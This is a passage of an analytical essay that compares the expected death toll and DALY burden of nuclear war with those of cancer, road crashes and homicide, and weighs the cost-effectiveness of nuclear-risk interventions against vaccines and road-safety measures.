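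| Cause | Chance of dying of it before age 75 |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 11.0% for men, 7.6% for women |
| Nuclear war, at 0.25% a year | 1.6% |
| Road crashes | about 1% |
| Nuclear war, at 0.1% a year | 0.7% |
| Nuclear war, at 0.05% a year | 0.4% |
| Homicide | about 0.4% |

The causes of death rank in the same order as in the yearly comparison, as they should when rates are constant. Public estimates of the risk from nuclear war have been far higher. Rendall cites American research from the 1980s in which people's answers implied about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Americans would face a higher risk than the world average in a war with Russia, but a one-in-three chance of death would still require a probability of war well above what most forecasters give.

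Horizons shorter than a lifetime can also lead each generation to neglect the risk. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.25% a year, a generation that looks 25 years ahead has a 94% chance of avoiding one, so it can reasonably put other problems first. If four generations in a row reason this way, the chance of war over the century is 22%. Rendall calls this buck-passing between generations, because each one enjoys the benefits of deterrence immediately and leaves much of the expected harm to its successors.

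A century suits questions about whether to keep relying on deterrence at all, but the result depends mostly on how the yearly risk of war changes. Starting from 0.1% a year, a constant risk gives a 9.5% chance of war in 100 years. If the risk falls by 2% of its value every year, the chance is 4%, and if it rises by 2% a year, the chance is 27%. Nobody could detect such a slow change from one year to the next. If a war would kill 800 million people, expected deaths over the century range from 34 million to 215 million. Cancer would kill 980 million people even if its yearly toll never grew. Road crashes would kill 116 million at today's rate, so whether nuclear war ranks above or below them depends on how its probability changes.

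## Counting years of life and future people instead of deaths

A count of deaths gives a ten-year-old killed in a war the same weight as an 85-year-old who dies of cancer. Health researchers often count years of life lost instead, meaning the years a person would probably have lived if that cause had not killed them. The GBD study takes this number from its standard life table, which is built from the lowest death rates in the world. In the 2019 version, a death at 10 counts as about 79 years lost, a death at 40 as about 49 and a death at 85 as about 10. The study uses the same table for Chad and Japan, so a death at a given age counts equally in both.

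A disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness. For any cause,

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with illness or injury × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The GBD researchers give cancer diagnosis and treatment a weight of about 0.29, so two years of treatment add about 0.6 DALYs. If the patient then dies at 70, the death adds another 21. Disability therefore adds only a few per cent to the burden of cancer. It adds more to the burden of road crashes, which WHO estimates injure 20 to 50 million people a year without killing them.

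### Years lost per death

The GBD cancer researchers estimate that cancer caused 271 million disability-adjusted life years in 2023, or 26 per death, of which about 25 are years of life lost. On the same life table, the average road victim, who dies in their early forties, loses about 47 years of life, and the average homicide victim, who dies in their mid-thirties, loses about 54.

If a nuclear war put everyone at the same risk of death, the average victim would lose about 56 years of life. Roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and have about 82 years left on the standard life table. Another 15% are aged 15 to 24 and have 70 years left, half are 25 to 64 and have 47, and a tenth are older and have 18. Famine would change the mix of ages, because it kills small children and old people first. If children under 15 made up half of the dead instead of a quarter, the average loss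 would rise to about 65 years.

The next table compares the causes at a 0.1% annual probability of a nuclear war that kills 800 million people on average.

| Cause | Deaths per year | Years lost per death | Years of life lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9.8 million | 25 | 245 million |
| Road crashes | 1.16 million | 47 | 55 million |
| Nuclear war (expected) | 800,000 | 56 | 45 million |
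| Homicide | 415,000 | 54 | 22 million |

The causes rank in the same order by deaths and by years of life lost, but cancer's total falls from 12 times that of nuclear war to 5.5 times. Counting only deaths before age 70 has a similar effect, with about 5 million from cancer and an expected 750,000 from nuclear war, a ratio of a little under 7.

Assuming an average toll of 800 million, the choice of measure changes the ranking only when the probability of nuclear war is between 0.55% and 1.2% a year. Above 0.55%, nuclear war exceeds cancer in expected years of life lost, and above 1.2% it also exceeds cancer in expected deaths. At Hellman's 1%, it ranks just below cancer by deaths (8 million against 9.8 million) and well above it by years (448 million against 245 million). At the nuclear experts' 0.25%, the expected loss of years is less than half that from cancer.

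Measured in years of life, cancer still outranks even the deadliest nuclear war at the superforecasters' annual probability of 0.05%, but only barely. A war that killed everyone alive would take about 465 billion years of life. Its expected yearly loss would match cancer's at an annual probability of 0.053%, compared with 0.12% when counting deaths.

These ratios depend on two choices of method. Using current life expectancy instead of the best in any country gives roughly 17 years lost per cancer death and 45 per war death, which lowers the ratio of cancer to nuclear war to less than five. In the 1990s the GBD researchers also counted each future year of life as worth 3% less than the one before it, a practice they later dropped. That discount gives about 18 years lost per cancer death and 27 per war death, which raises the ratio to about eight.

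### The Lancet Commission's estimate

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health made the broadest attempt so far to put nuclear war on the same DALY scale as ordinary causes of ill health. It presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs are Christopher Murray, who directs the University of Washington institute that runs the GBD study, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* (Lay 2026) reports that the 35 commissioners began three years earlier with the threats of conflict, climate and pandemics in mind.

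The commissioners considered hundreds of threats and chose 17. Each had to be able to destroy a great many years of healthy life, and governments or companies had to have a realistic way to reduce it. For each threat, the commissioners modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two, in DALYs, is the loss that policy could avoid. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that 15 of the threats have more than a billion avoidable DALYs each, about the loss from two COVID-19 pandemics. The commissioners treated the other two, the malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine, separately because they could cause human extinction.

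| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |
| Collapse of international health aid | up to 1.5 billion |

The nuclear figure comes from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), which also estimates that prevention could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100. Both numbers already account for the probability of war. Spread over 75 years, they come to about 1.8 million expected deaths and 125 million DALYs a year. The deaths are in the upper part of the range of 400,000 to 2.4 million calculated earlier from the forecasts and illustrative wars. Cancer now causes more than twice as many DALYs a year as the nuclear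 estimate and more than five times as many deaths.

The Commission's figures imply 70 DALYs per death, more than the 56 years that the average living person would lose. Child deaths in a famine and illness among survivors could each explain some of the gap. Subtracting total deaths in one future from those in another might explain more of it. Most people killed in a war in 2040 would have died of something else by 2100, so the subtraction could leave out some of the war's victims. At 56 years per death, 9.35 billion DALYs would correspond to about 167 million deaths.

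The probability behind these totals comes from forecasts, because the commissioners had no historical record of nuclear wars to model. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the odds to the 2022 forecasting tournament. If all 133 million expected deaths came from wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity, such a war would have to kill 3.3 billion people on average given the superforecasters' 4% chance of one by 2100, or 1.7 billion given the experts' 8%. Those tolls are believable only if famine follows. In the illustrative mix of wars used earlier, the wars with famine kill 2.7 billion on average, so the total is reasonably consistent with the odds.

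An average toll of 800 million and a 17% chance of war by 2100, or about 0.24% a year, also give 133 million expected deaths. We cannot tell from the total alone whether the danger lies in frequent moderate wars or rare enormous ones.

The commissioners have limited confidence in the number. The science writer Julian Cribb (2026) reports in the post *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that they gave outcomes ranging from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors, and called their conclusion about the two extinction threats "tenuous". They also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Like the earlier list of 60 incidents, these counts hardly change the yearly probability.

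The commissioners left asteroids off the list as too improbable, and the 1993 estimate of 3,000 expected deaths a year from large impacts supports that decision. At that rate, the expected toll by 2100 is 225,000 deaths, or about 13 million DALYs at 56 years per death, which is roughly one eightieth of a billion.

### Why the totals do not add up, and what "avoidable" leaves out

The seven figures in the table sum to about 76 billion DALYs, equal to about 31% of the 246 billion that the Commission forecasts for all disease and injury from 2025 to 2100. This does not mean that the seven threats cause 31% of the world's ill health, for two reasons.

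One is overlap, because the commissioners, as Dockrill explains, calculated the burden of each threat separately. Suppose that a group of heart attacks causes the loss of 1,000 DALYs, and that each one requires both smoking and high blood pressure. Ending smoking would prevent the whole loss, and so would treating everyone's blood pressure. Separate calculations therefore attribute 1,000 DALYs to each threat, for a total of 2,000, twice the actual loss. Obesity, inequality and poor education overlap in the same way, since poorly educated people tend to have lower incomes and worse health.

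The other is that avoidable loss is the gap between two futures, while total loss is the burden in one. Suppose a disease would cause 10 billion DALYs on present trends, 7 billion in the best plausible future and 12 billion in the worst. Its avoidable loss is the 5 billion between best and worst, although the best policies would prevent only 3 billion compared with present trends. Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner at University College London, told Lay that the purpose was to show policymakers how much difference acting could make.

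This choice makes nuclear war look worse relative to cancer. The best plausible future presumably contains no nuclear war, so nearly all the expected loss from nuclear war is avoidable, while much of the loss from cancer is not. Cancer, road crashes and homicide are all missing from the list. The commissioners mostly listed underlying causes, and cancer's burden is spread among smoking, obesity, alcohol, air pollution and ageing. A cause can be missing from the list and still be large. If yearly deaths stayed at today's level, road crashes would take about 4 billion years of life by 2100 and homicide about 1.7 billion.

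As a rough comparison, cancer would total about 20 billion DALYs over 75 years if its yearly burden stayed at 271 million. The GBD cancer researchers attribute about 42% of cancer deaths to known risk factors such as tobacco. Removing all of those risks at once would avoid about 8.5 billion DALYs, close to the 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. Better treatment and growth in cases would both raise the avoidable total for cancer. Even so, the two are of similar size on this measure, whereas cancer was far ahead in the count of deaths.

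DALY totals also include no loss for people who never exist, which matters for extinction. Part of the DALY gain from better education, for example, comes from slower population growth, because a smaller population has fewer people to fall ill. If a war killed everyone in 2050, the total would include the years lost by the people then alive, but the world's burden of disease would be zero from 2051.

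Extinction makes up only part of the Commission's nuclear figure of 9.35 billion DALYs. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.07%, and the median nuclear expert put it at about 0.55%. Multiplied by the 465 billion years that everyone alive would lose, these odds give 0.3 billion and 2.6 billion DALYs, or 4% and 27% of the Commission's figure. Obesity has two and a half times as many avoidable DALYs as nuclear conflict. The commissioners still put nuclear conflict at the top of their pyramid of threats because it could end the species, a loss that DALYs barely capture.

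### The argument from future people

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued for giving extinction special weight. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

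With 8.3 billion people alive today, the 99% war would kill 8.2 billion and leave 83 million, about the population of Germany. The 100% war would kill those 83 million as well. If we count only deaths, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Parfit argued that the second step is worse, because the 83 million could rebuild. If their number grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8.3 billion in less than 500 years. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction would also prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

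Parfit thought that people with different values could agree on this. Utilitarians would regret the happiness that future people would have had. Others, who see little value in a larger sum of happiness, would regret the end of science, art and moral progress.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had quantified the same idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983. He assumed a steady population, lives of 100 years and a species that lasts 10 million years, and estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come. By that measure, he wrote, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

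Max Tegmark raises the stakes further in *Life 3.0* (2017). He suspects that humans may be the only life in the observable universe advanced enough to build telescopes, and thinks that a universe with nobody to experience it would be a waste of space. On this view, extinction would also prevent everything that human descendants might do in other galaxies. Parfit's argument assumes only a long human future on Earth, while Tegmark's also assumes that nobody else is out there and that people could settle other star systems.

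Counting future people can reverse the yearly comparison. The superforecasters' 0.07% risk of extinction by 2100 is roughly 0.001% a year. About 130 million people are born each year, so a million years at that rate would add 130 trillion people. A 0.001% yearly chance of losing them comes to over a billion expected lives a year, more than 100 times the number of cancer deaths. The expected loss would match cancer deaths even if humanity had only another 8,000 years. At the experts' 0.55%, about 1,000 years would be enough.

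### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers think that no one loses anything when a life never begins. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would be terrible because 8.3 billion people would die and lose 465 billion years of life, so the results of the earlier calculations don't change. The view fits the common belief that a couple who could have a happy child do no wrong to that child by not having one.

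Parfit's best-known objection is the non-identity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes which people exist. Suppose today's leaders exhaust the world's resources, and people in 2300 live badly but still find life worth living. If the leaders had conserved resources, those people would never have existed, so the leaders have made none of them worse off. If only harm to particular people counts, the leaders did nothing wrong to anyone in 2300, a conclusion few people accept.

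A middle position avoids the problem by counting how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, without treating a smaller number of them as a loss. It gives extinction no extra weight, but it adds to the harm counted from wars that leave survivors, since later generations would inherit ruined cities, a thinner ozone layer and weaker institutions. None of the estimates of expected deaths or DALYs includes much of this later harm.

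Another reply grants that future people count but questions how many there will be. Humanity faces other dangers besides nuclear war, and if they stay as high as they are, the future is short. Call the total yearly chance of extinction r, the part due to nuclear war q, and the number of births per year B. Humanity would last 1/r years on average, so extinction would prevent B/r births, and

expected future lives lost per year = q × B / r

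If the risk of extinction stays constant, only nuclear war's share of it matters. The tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 1%, and the median expert put it at about 6%. Nuclear war's share is 7% of the first figure and 9% of the second. Multiplying those shares by 130 million births a year gives 10 to 12 million lives a year, about the number of cancer deaths. That is modest next to what Sagan's factor of a million would suggest. The enormous figures depend on the danger dropping sharply after this century and staying low, and nobody has much evidence about whether it will.

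Scouras doubts that nuclear war could end humanity. In the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, with no trade, about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people would still have food. Australia and New Zealand fared much better than the northern countries, and most of the soot would fall out within about a decade. The tournament's forecasters largely agreed with Scouras. Their median forecasts imply that only about 2% (superforecasters) or 7% (experts) of nuclear wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity would cause extinction.

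The doubt is well founded for a single war and a single famine. It is weaker for a series of epidemics, further wars and failed harvests, since no model covers that. Parfit's reasoning also applies to a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild after, although nobody knows how likely that is.

Those who count future people can answer that even a remote chance of extinction is enough to make the expected loss large. Suppose a large nuclear war has a 0.1% probability each year and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With 130 trillion future people at stake, the expected loss is 130,000 lives a year, about a third of the number lost to homicide. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the expected loss is 130 lives a year. No evidence about nuclear war can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, so at that level the result depends on the chance one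 assumes.

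## Using the comparison to decide what to work on

The next dollar or hour of work does the most good where it prevents the most deaths. That is not always the cause that kills the most people, because a large death toll can be harder to reduce than a small one.

Suppose that nuclear war has an annual probability of 0.25% and would kill 100 million people. Expected deaths are then 250,000 a year, and a measure that cut the probability by a tenth would save 25,000 lives a year on average. Saving as many people from road crashes would mean cutting road deaths by 2.2%, and for cancer it would take a cut of only 0.26%. The best choice depends on which of these cuts is cheapest to achieve, which the tolls alone cannot tell us. The general formula is

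deaths prevented per dollar = yearly deaths × share the measure would prevent × chance that it succeeds ÷ yearly cost

Existing spending matters too, because the first money spent on a problem usually goes to the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, of which only about $30 million comes from philanthropy. Such low spending makes it more likely, but not certain, that good opportunities remain. 80,000 Hours also warns that work on nuclear risk has a real chance of doing harm, which is rare in cancer prevention.

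### What particular policies might do to nuclear risk

Williams and colleagues asked the experts and superforecasters in their 2024 survey how six policies would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They also asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy, and how much it would help to give a nonprofit $500 million to campaign for it. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption, without and with $500 million (experts) | Same (superforecasters) |
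|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Assessment of risks from AI | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty against making more bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |

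The network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure line to one another that could survive physical damage and cyberattacks. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways a false alarm, a malfunction or human error could lead it to launch, and plan how to prevent them. Doubters said that some states leave existing hotlines unanswered, that accidents make up little of the risk, and that North Korea and Israel would probably not take part in reviews.

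About 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters expected that ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk by slowing the American response and weakening deterrence.

These answers give a rough estimate of the cost of saving a life. The median expert thought that the communications network would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and that the $500 million would raise the chance of adoption by 10 points. Multiplying the two gives a 0.085% chance, or about 1 in 1,200, that the money prevents a catastrophe. With the earlier average toll of 800 million deaths, the money would save an expected 680,000 lives for about $740 each. The superforecasters' medians (0.1 points and 8 points) give 64,000 lives at about $7,800 each. For failsafe reviews, the same method gives about $830 a life for the experts and $21,000 for the superforecasters.

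Those figures are fragile:

- A quarter of the experts thought that the network would lower the risk by 0.02 points or less, which puts the cost above $31,000 a life.
- Without famine, the average toll falls to about 190 million and every cost rises fourfold.
- The median expert thought that the money would multiply the chance of adopting the network by 1.4, while the group's two median forecasts imply 1.7. Using 1.4 raises the cost from $740 to about $1,200.
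- The calculation leaves out what governments would spend on the network and any lives it saved after 2045.

### Measured ways to prevent road deaths and cancer

Researchers from Georgetown University put stickers in Kenyan minibuses urging passengers to speak up when a driver was reckless. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, reviews the campaign for donors in *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018). The stickers halved accidents in the first randomised trial, which covered 2,276 long-distance minibuses, and cut them by 25% in a larger trial of more than 12,000 vehicles.

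WTOP's *Kenya Finds a New Way to Curb Large Number of Traffic Deaths* (2016) gives the researchers' estimate that the stickers prevented 140 accidents and saved 55 lives a year. More than 8,000 vehicles received stickers in the larger trial, and the later programme cost $18.41 per vehicle a year. At that rate, the trial would have cost about $2,700 per life saved. J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya* puts the cost at $10 to $45 per disability-adjusted life-year, which is somewhat more cost-effective.

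GiveWell discounted the results heavily. In the larger trial, the vehicles that received stickers already had more accidents than the others, so some of the later fall in accidents may have been a return to normal. They drove only about 1 km/h slower on average, passengers did not report complaining more, and after six months only about 20% of the vehicles checked still had all their stickers. GiveWell's best guess was that the campaign did about as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash. Its bar for funding in 2021 was about ten times that, so saving a life with stickers probably costs tens of thousands of dollars.

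A vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer, is a stronger candidate. GiveWell's *HPV Vaccination to Prevent Cervical Cancer* (2020) cites a modelling estimate that vaccinating 1,000 girls prevents 22 deaths in Africa, 11 in Southeast Asia and 5 in Europe. Geddes (2026), in *New study*, reports a newer average of 11.2 across 117 low- and middle-income countries, the highest of the 14 vaccine programmes the researchers compared.

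CEARCH's calculation sheet, *Marginal Expected Value of Lobbying for Arsenal Limitation to Mitigate Nuclear War*, uses $4,601 as the cost of saving a life through a GiveWell top charity in 2022. HPV vaccination in Africa would match or beat that at a cost of up to about $100 per girl. Most of the deaths it prevented would have occurred decades later, since the average woman who dies of cervical cancer is 59.

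Cervical cancer causes only about 3% of cancer deaths, so the total number of cancer deaths is a poor guide to where money does the most good. Extra money may not help even a good measure. In 2020, GiveWell decided against funding HPV vaccination because doses were in short supply, and extra donations would have vaccinated few additional girls. By 2026, according to Geddes, tight health budgets were forcing countries to choose between vaccines, so a lack of money may now be limiting vaccination.

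The effects of campaigning for better laws are harder to measure, but campaigning may be cheap. Rethink Priorities' *Road safety* recommends that donors consider funding it in Pakistan and Thailand, where urban speed limits are 80 to 90 km/h.

### CEARCH's estimates for nuclear work

In 2023 Tan estimated that lobbying the United States, Russia and China to limit their arsenals would save 3.34 million DALYs per $100,000. That is about 5,000 times as much as a GiveWell top charity, or roughly one dollar per life. The estimate combines five assumptions:

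1. Nuclear war has an annual probability of 0.6% and kills 3.22 billion people on average.
2. Ending the risk would bring benefits worth 52 years at today's level, after allowing for the chance that countries rebuild their arsenals.
3. Limiting each country to 350 warheads, about China's arsenal at the time, would remove 48% of the expected harm.
4. A campaign would cost $17.6 million.
5. It would have a 1.5% chance of success.

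The estimated chance of success is poorly supported. Tan got 17% from the record of past arms control talks, and 0.0000021% by multiplying separate guesses of 0.7% for the United States, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia. Tan then settled on 1.5%. The product isn't the chance of a three-way deal, because each guess assumes that the other two countries agree. The geometric mean of 17% and 0.0000021% is 0.006%. Using that figure would by itself cut the result from 5,000 times a top charity to about 20 times.

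The headline figure also seems to contain an arithmetic error. The campaign's chance of success multiplied by the harm it would remove is 0.7%, and dividing that by the cost gives about 1.5 million DALYs per $100,000, less than half the published number. The calculation matches the published number only without the 48%.

Tan expected the estimate to fall with more research, partly because of the "optimizer's curse". Researchers who pick the highest of many rough estimates tend to pick one that is too high. CEARCH's own estimates are unstable. Its previous analysis, of abolishing nuclear weapons, found only 248 DALYs per $100,000, or 40% of a top charity's result. The 250-fold drop in CEARCH's estimate of yearly famine deaths, described earlier, would also cut 5,000 to about 20.

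CEARCH has since turned to preparing for famine. It estimates that spending about $1 million to persuade a few key governments to plan for food distribution, continued trade and changes in farming would avert 6,000 expected deaths, at about $170 each. By its estimate, this is 30 times as cost-effective as a top charity. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) also found that preparing new food sources would cost far less per life saved than the best current programmes. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on such foods.

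| Measure | Approximate cost per life saved | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting arsenals (Tan) | $1 | One week of desk research |
| Famine planning (CEARCH) | $170 | Model of war, cooling and policy |
| Crisis communications network | $740 to $7,800 | Median forecasts and an 800 million toll |
| Failsafe reviews | $830 to $21,000 | Median forecasts and an 800 million toll |
| Minibus stickers, at face value | $2,700 | Randomised trial |
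| GiveWell top charity in 2022 | $4,600 | GiveWell's estimate |
| Minibus stickers, after discounts | Tens of thousands of dollars | Trials and GiveWell's judgement |

The cheapest measures in the table have the weakest evidence. If scrutiny can shrink the results of a randomised trial more than tenfold, it could shrink the estimates for these measures much more. Even so, famine planning could be 25 times less effective than CEARCH estimates and still match a top charity.

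### Whether nuclear weapons save lives

All these figures count the deaths that nuclear weapons might cause, but the weapons may also have prevented wars. There has been no world war since 1945, and supporters of deterrence attribute this to fear of nuclear retaliation. If they are right, the net death toll from keeping nuclear weapons is lower than these figures, and the weapons could even save more lives than they take.

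The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review made this case with a chart of war deaths since 1600 as a share of world population, showing lower losses in the nuclear era than at any earlier time. Scouras calls the chart fatally flawed in a report republished by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He and two colleagues could not reproduce it from the Defense Department's data. They found that it combined incompatible databases, adjusted incorrectly for world population, and grouped the years into periods of different lengths, which can hide peaks and troughs.

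Their corrected year-by-year chart shows that war deaths since the Second World War, as a share of population, are similar to those in many earlier periods. Quiet periods usually follow major wars, so the present one might have happened without nuclear weapons. The largest wars have also become deadlier over time. Scouras concludes that the data give no basis for expecting nuclear weapons to keep preventing large wars, and that even a well-made chart could show only a correlation.

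Supporters of deterrence can reply that the corrected chart doesn't show that nuclear weapons failed to prevent wars either. They can also cite Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued that more nuclear states would make the world safer. Scouras, who cites Waltz, agrees that nuclear-armed states have been very reluctant to fight each other directly. India and Pakistan have done so twice, though.

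Nuclear weapons might save lives by preventing large wars, and a rough calculation suggests how many. The model of past wars described earlier gives a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or about 0.56% a year. If nuclear weapons prevent every such war, and each would kill 80 million people, they save about 450,000 lives a year on average. If war deaths grow in line with population, which has more than tripled since 1940, the figure is about 1.6 million. Expected deaths from nuclear war are about 800,000 a year at a 0.1% annual probability, so the number of lives saved could be anywhere from about half to twice the number lost.

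That calculation gives a high estimate of the lives nuclear weapons save, because it assumes that they prevent every very large war. Tan's estimate is at the other extreme. He estimated that nuclear weapons lower the yearly chance of conventional war between the nuclear powers by 0.03 percentage points and that an average war kills 311,000 people, which gives fewer than 100 lives saved a year. But 311,000 is the average for all recent wars, and a war between great powers would probably kill far more. The true figure could be almost anywhere between these estimates.

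The objection matters most for proposals to abolish nuclear weapons or cut arsenals deeply. It has little force against failsafe reviews, because deterrence doesn't depend on the chance of launching by mistake. It also has little force against famine planning, which would save lives after a war had started. Scouras favours slow, measured cuts that keep parity with the largest adversary, because nobody knows whether many proposed policies would raise or lower the overall risk.

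### Whether mass death should count for more

If we compare risks by expected deaths, a sure loss of 1,000 lives is as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. Many people would accept a somewhat higher average number of deaths to avoid the chance of losing a billion. Analysts can express this preference by raising the number of deaths in a single event to a power slightly above 1.

Small changes in that power have large effects. With a power of 1.12, an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 174 separate deaths, and a war that kills 800 million people counts about 12 times as heavily as the same number of separate deaths. At a 0.1% annual probability, nuclear war would then weigh about as much as cancer. With a power of 1.2, it would weigh far more.

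The best argument for giving mass deaths extra weight is that they cause harm that isn't included in the death count. Relatives, hospitals and employers carry on after a single death, but if half a country died, the survivors would lose the people and institutions that would have helped them recover. They might lose their country's culture too, and in the most extreme case there would be no survivors.

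But much of this harm consists of further deaths and lost future lives, which analysts can estimate and add to the toll. Also raising the toll to a power greater than one would then count them twice. The remaining argument for doing so is that a death is worse when many other people die at the same time, which is hard to defend to the family of someone who died alone.

Giving extra weight to deaths from nuclear war can also mean saving fewer people. A government that counts each nuclear death as 12 cancer deaths would pay up to $55,000 to prevent one expected death from war, when the same money could save 12 people through a top charity. Fairness doesn't clearly favour extra weight either. Suppose a village of 1,000 people must choose between a plan that will certainly kill one particular villager and a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Both have one expected death. The first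 avoids catastrophe, but some people would choose the second because it shares the risk equally.

A modest extra weight for the loss of institutions and culture seems reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough to decide the ranking by itself.

### Acting on an average when the probability is poorly known

Even on the median expert's figures, the $500 million for a crisis communications network has about a 99.9% chance of preventing no catastrophe. Nobody could check whether the network had worked, since a century without nuclear war would look the same whether or not the network had prevented one. A donor who pays for vaccines can at least count the vaccinated girls and change course if the programme fails.

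One argument for using averages anyway is that, as noted earlier, any decision about how much attention to give nuclear war already implies a probability. Williams and colleagues add that precision can help. They cite a 2018 study in which precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad ranges, though they accept that numbers can make forecasters seem more certain than they are. Averages also work well for a society that faces many independent risks. If it funds 1,000 projects, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

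The case against is strongest when the estimate is mostly error. Suppose a measured programme appears to be 10 times as cost-effective as a top charity, with a typical error of a factor of two, and a nuclear project appears to be 5,000 times as cost-effective, with a typical error of a factor of 100. Bayes' theorem combines each estimate with a prior belief about how much programmes really differ, centred on the cost-effectiveness of a top charity. The table gives the average cost-effectiveness after that adjustment, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

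| How much programmes really differ | Measured programme | Nuclear project |
|---|---|---|
| Typically by a factor of 3 | 6.2 times a top charity | 3 times |
| Typically by a factor of 10 | 10 times | 46 times |

If programmes differ only moderately in effectiveness, the vaccine, whose effect has been measured, is the better choice even though its headline estimate is far lower. If they differ widely, the nuclear project is better, though its expected benefit is less than a hundredth of the claimed figure. Programmes plausibly do differ widely, because preventing a war could save far more lives than any vaccine. But the nuclear project's average of 46 depends on a small chance of an enormous success, so a donor who chooses it will probably do less good than one who chooses the vaccine.

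This adjustment still assumes that the project does no harm. If an arms control campaign is as likely to raise the risk of war as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people a war would kill. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect is therefore a better reason to hold back from a project than uncertainty about its size. It is also a reason to prefer measures that few people expect to raise the risk. In the 2024 survey, no expert or superforecaster thought the crisis communications network or failsafe reviews would increase it.

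Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, acknowledges that nobody knows well which nuclear measures work. It recommends neglected strategies, especially ways to limit the damage after the first weapon explodes, and a principle it calls "robust diversification". Splitting money between measures that rest on different assumptions saves fewer lives in expectation if one estimate is right, but it makes it less likely that a single mistaken assumption wastes all the money. The same reasoning supports funding both nuclear work and vaccines while the estimates for nuclear work remain this uncertain.
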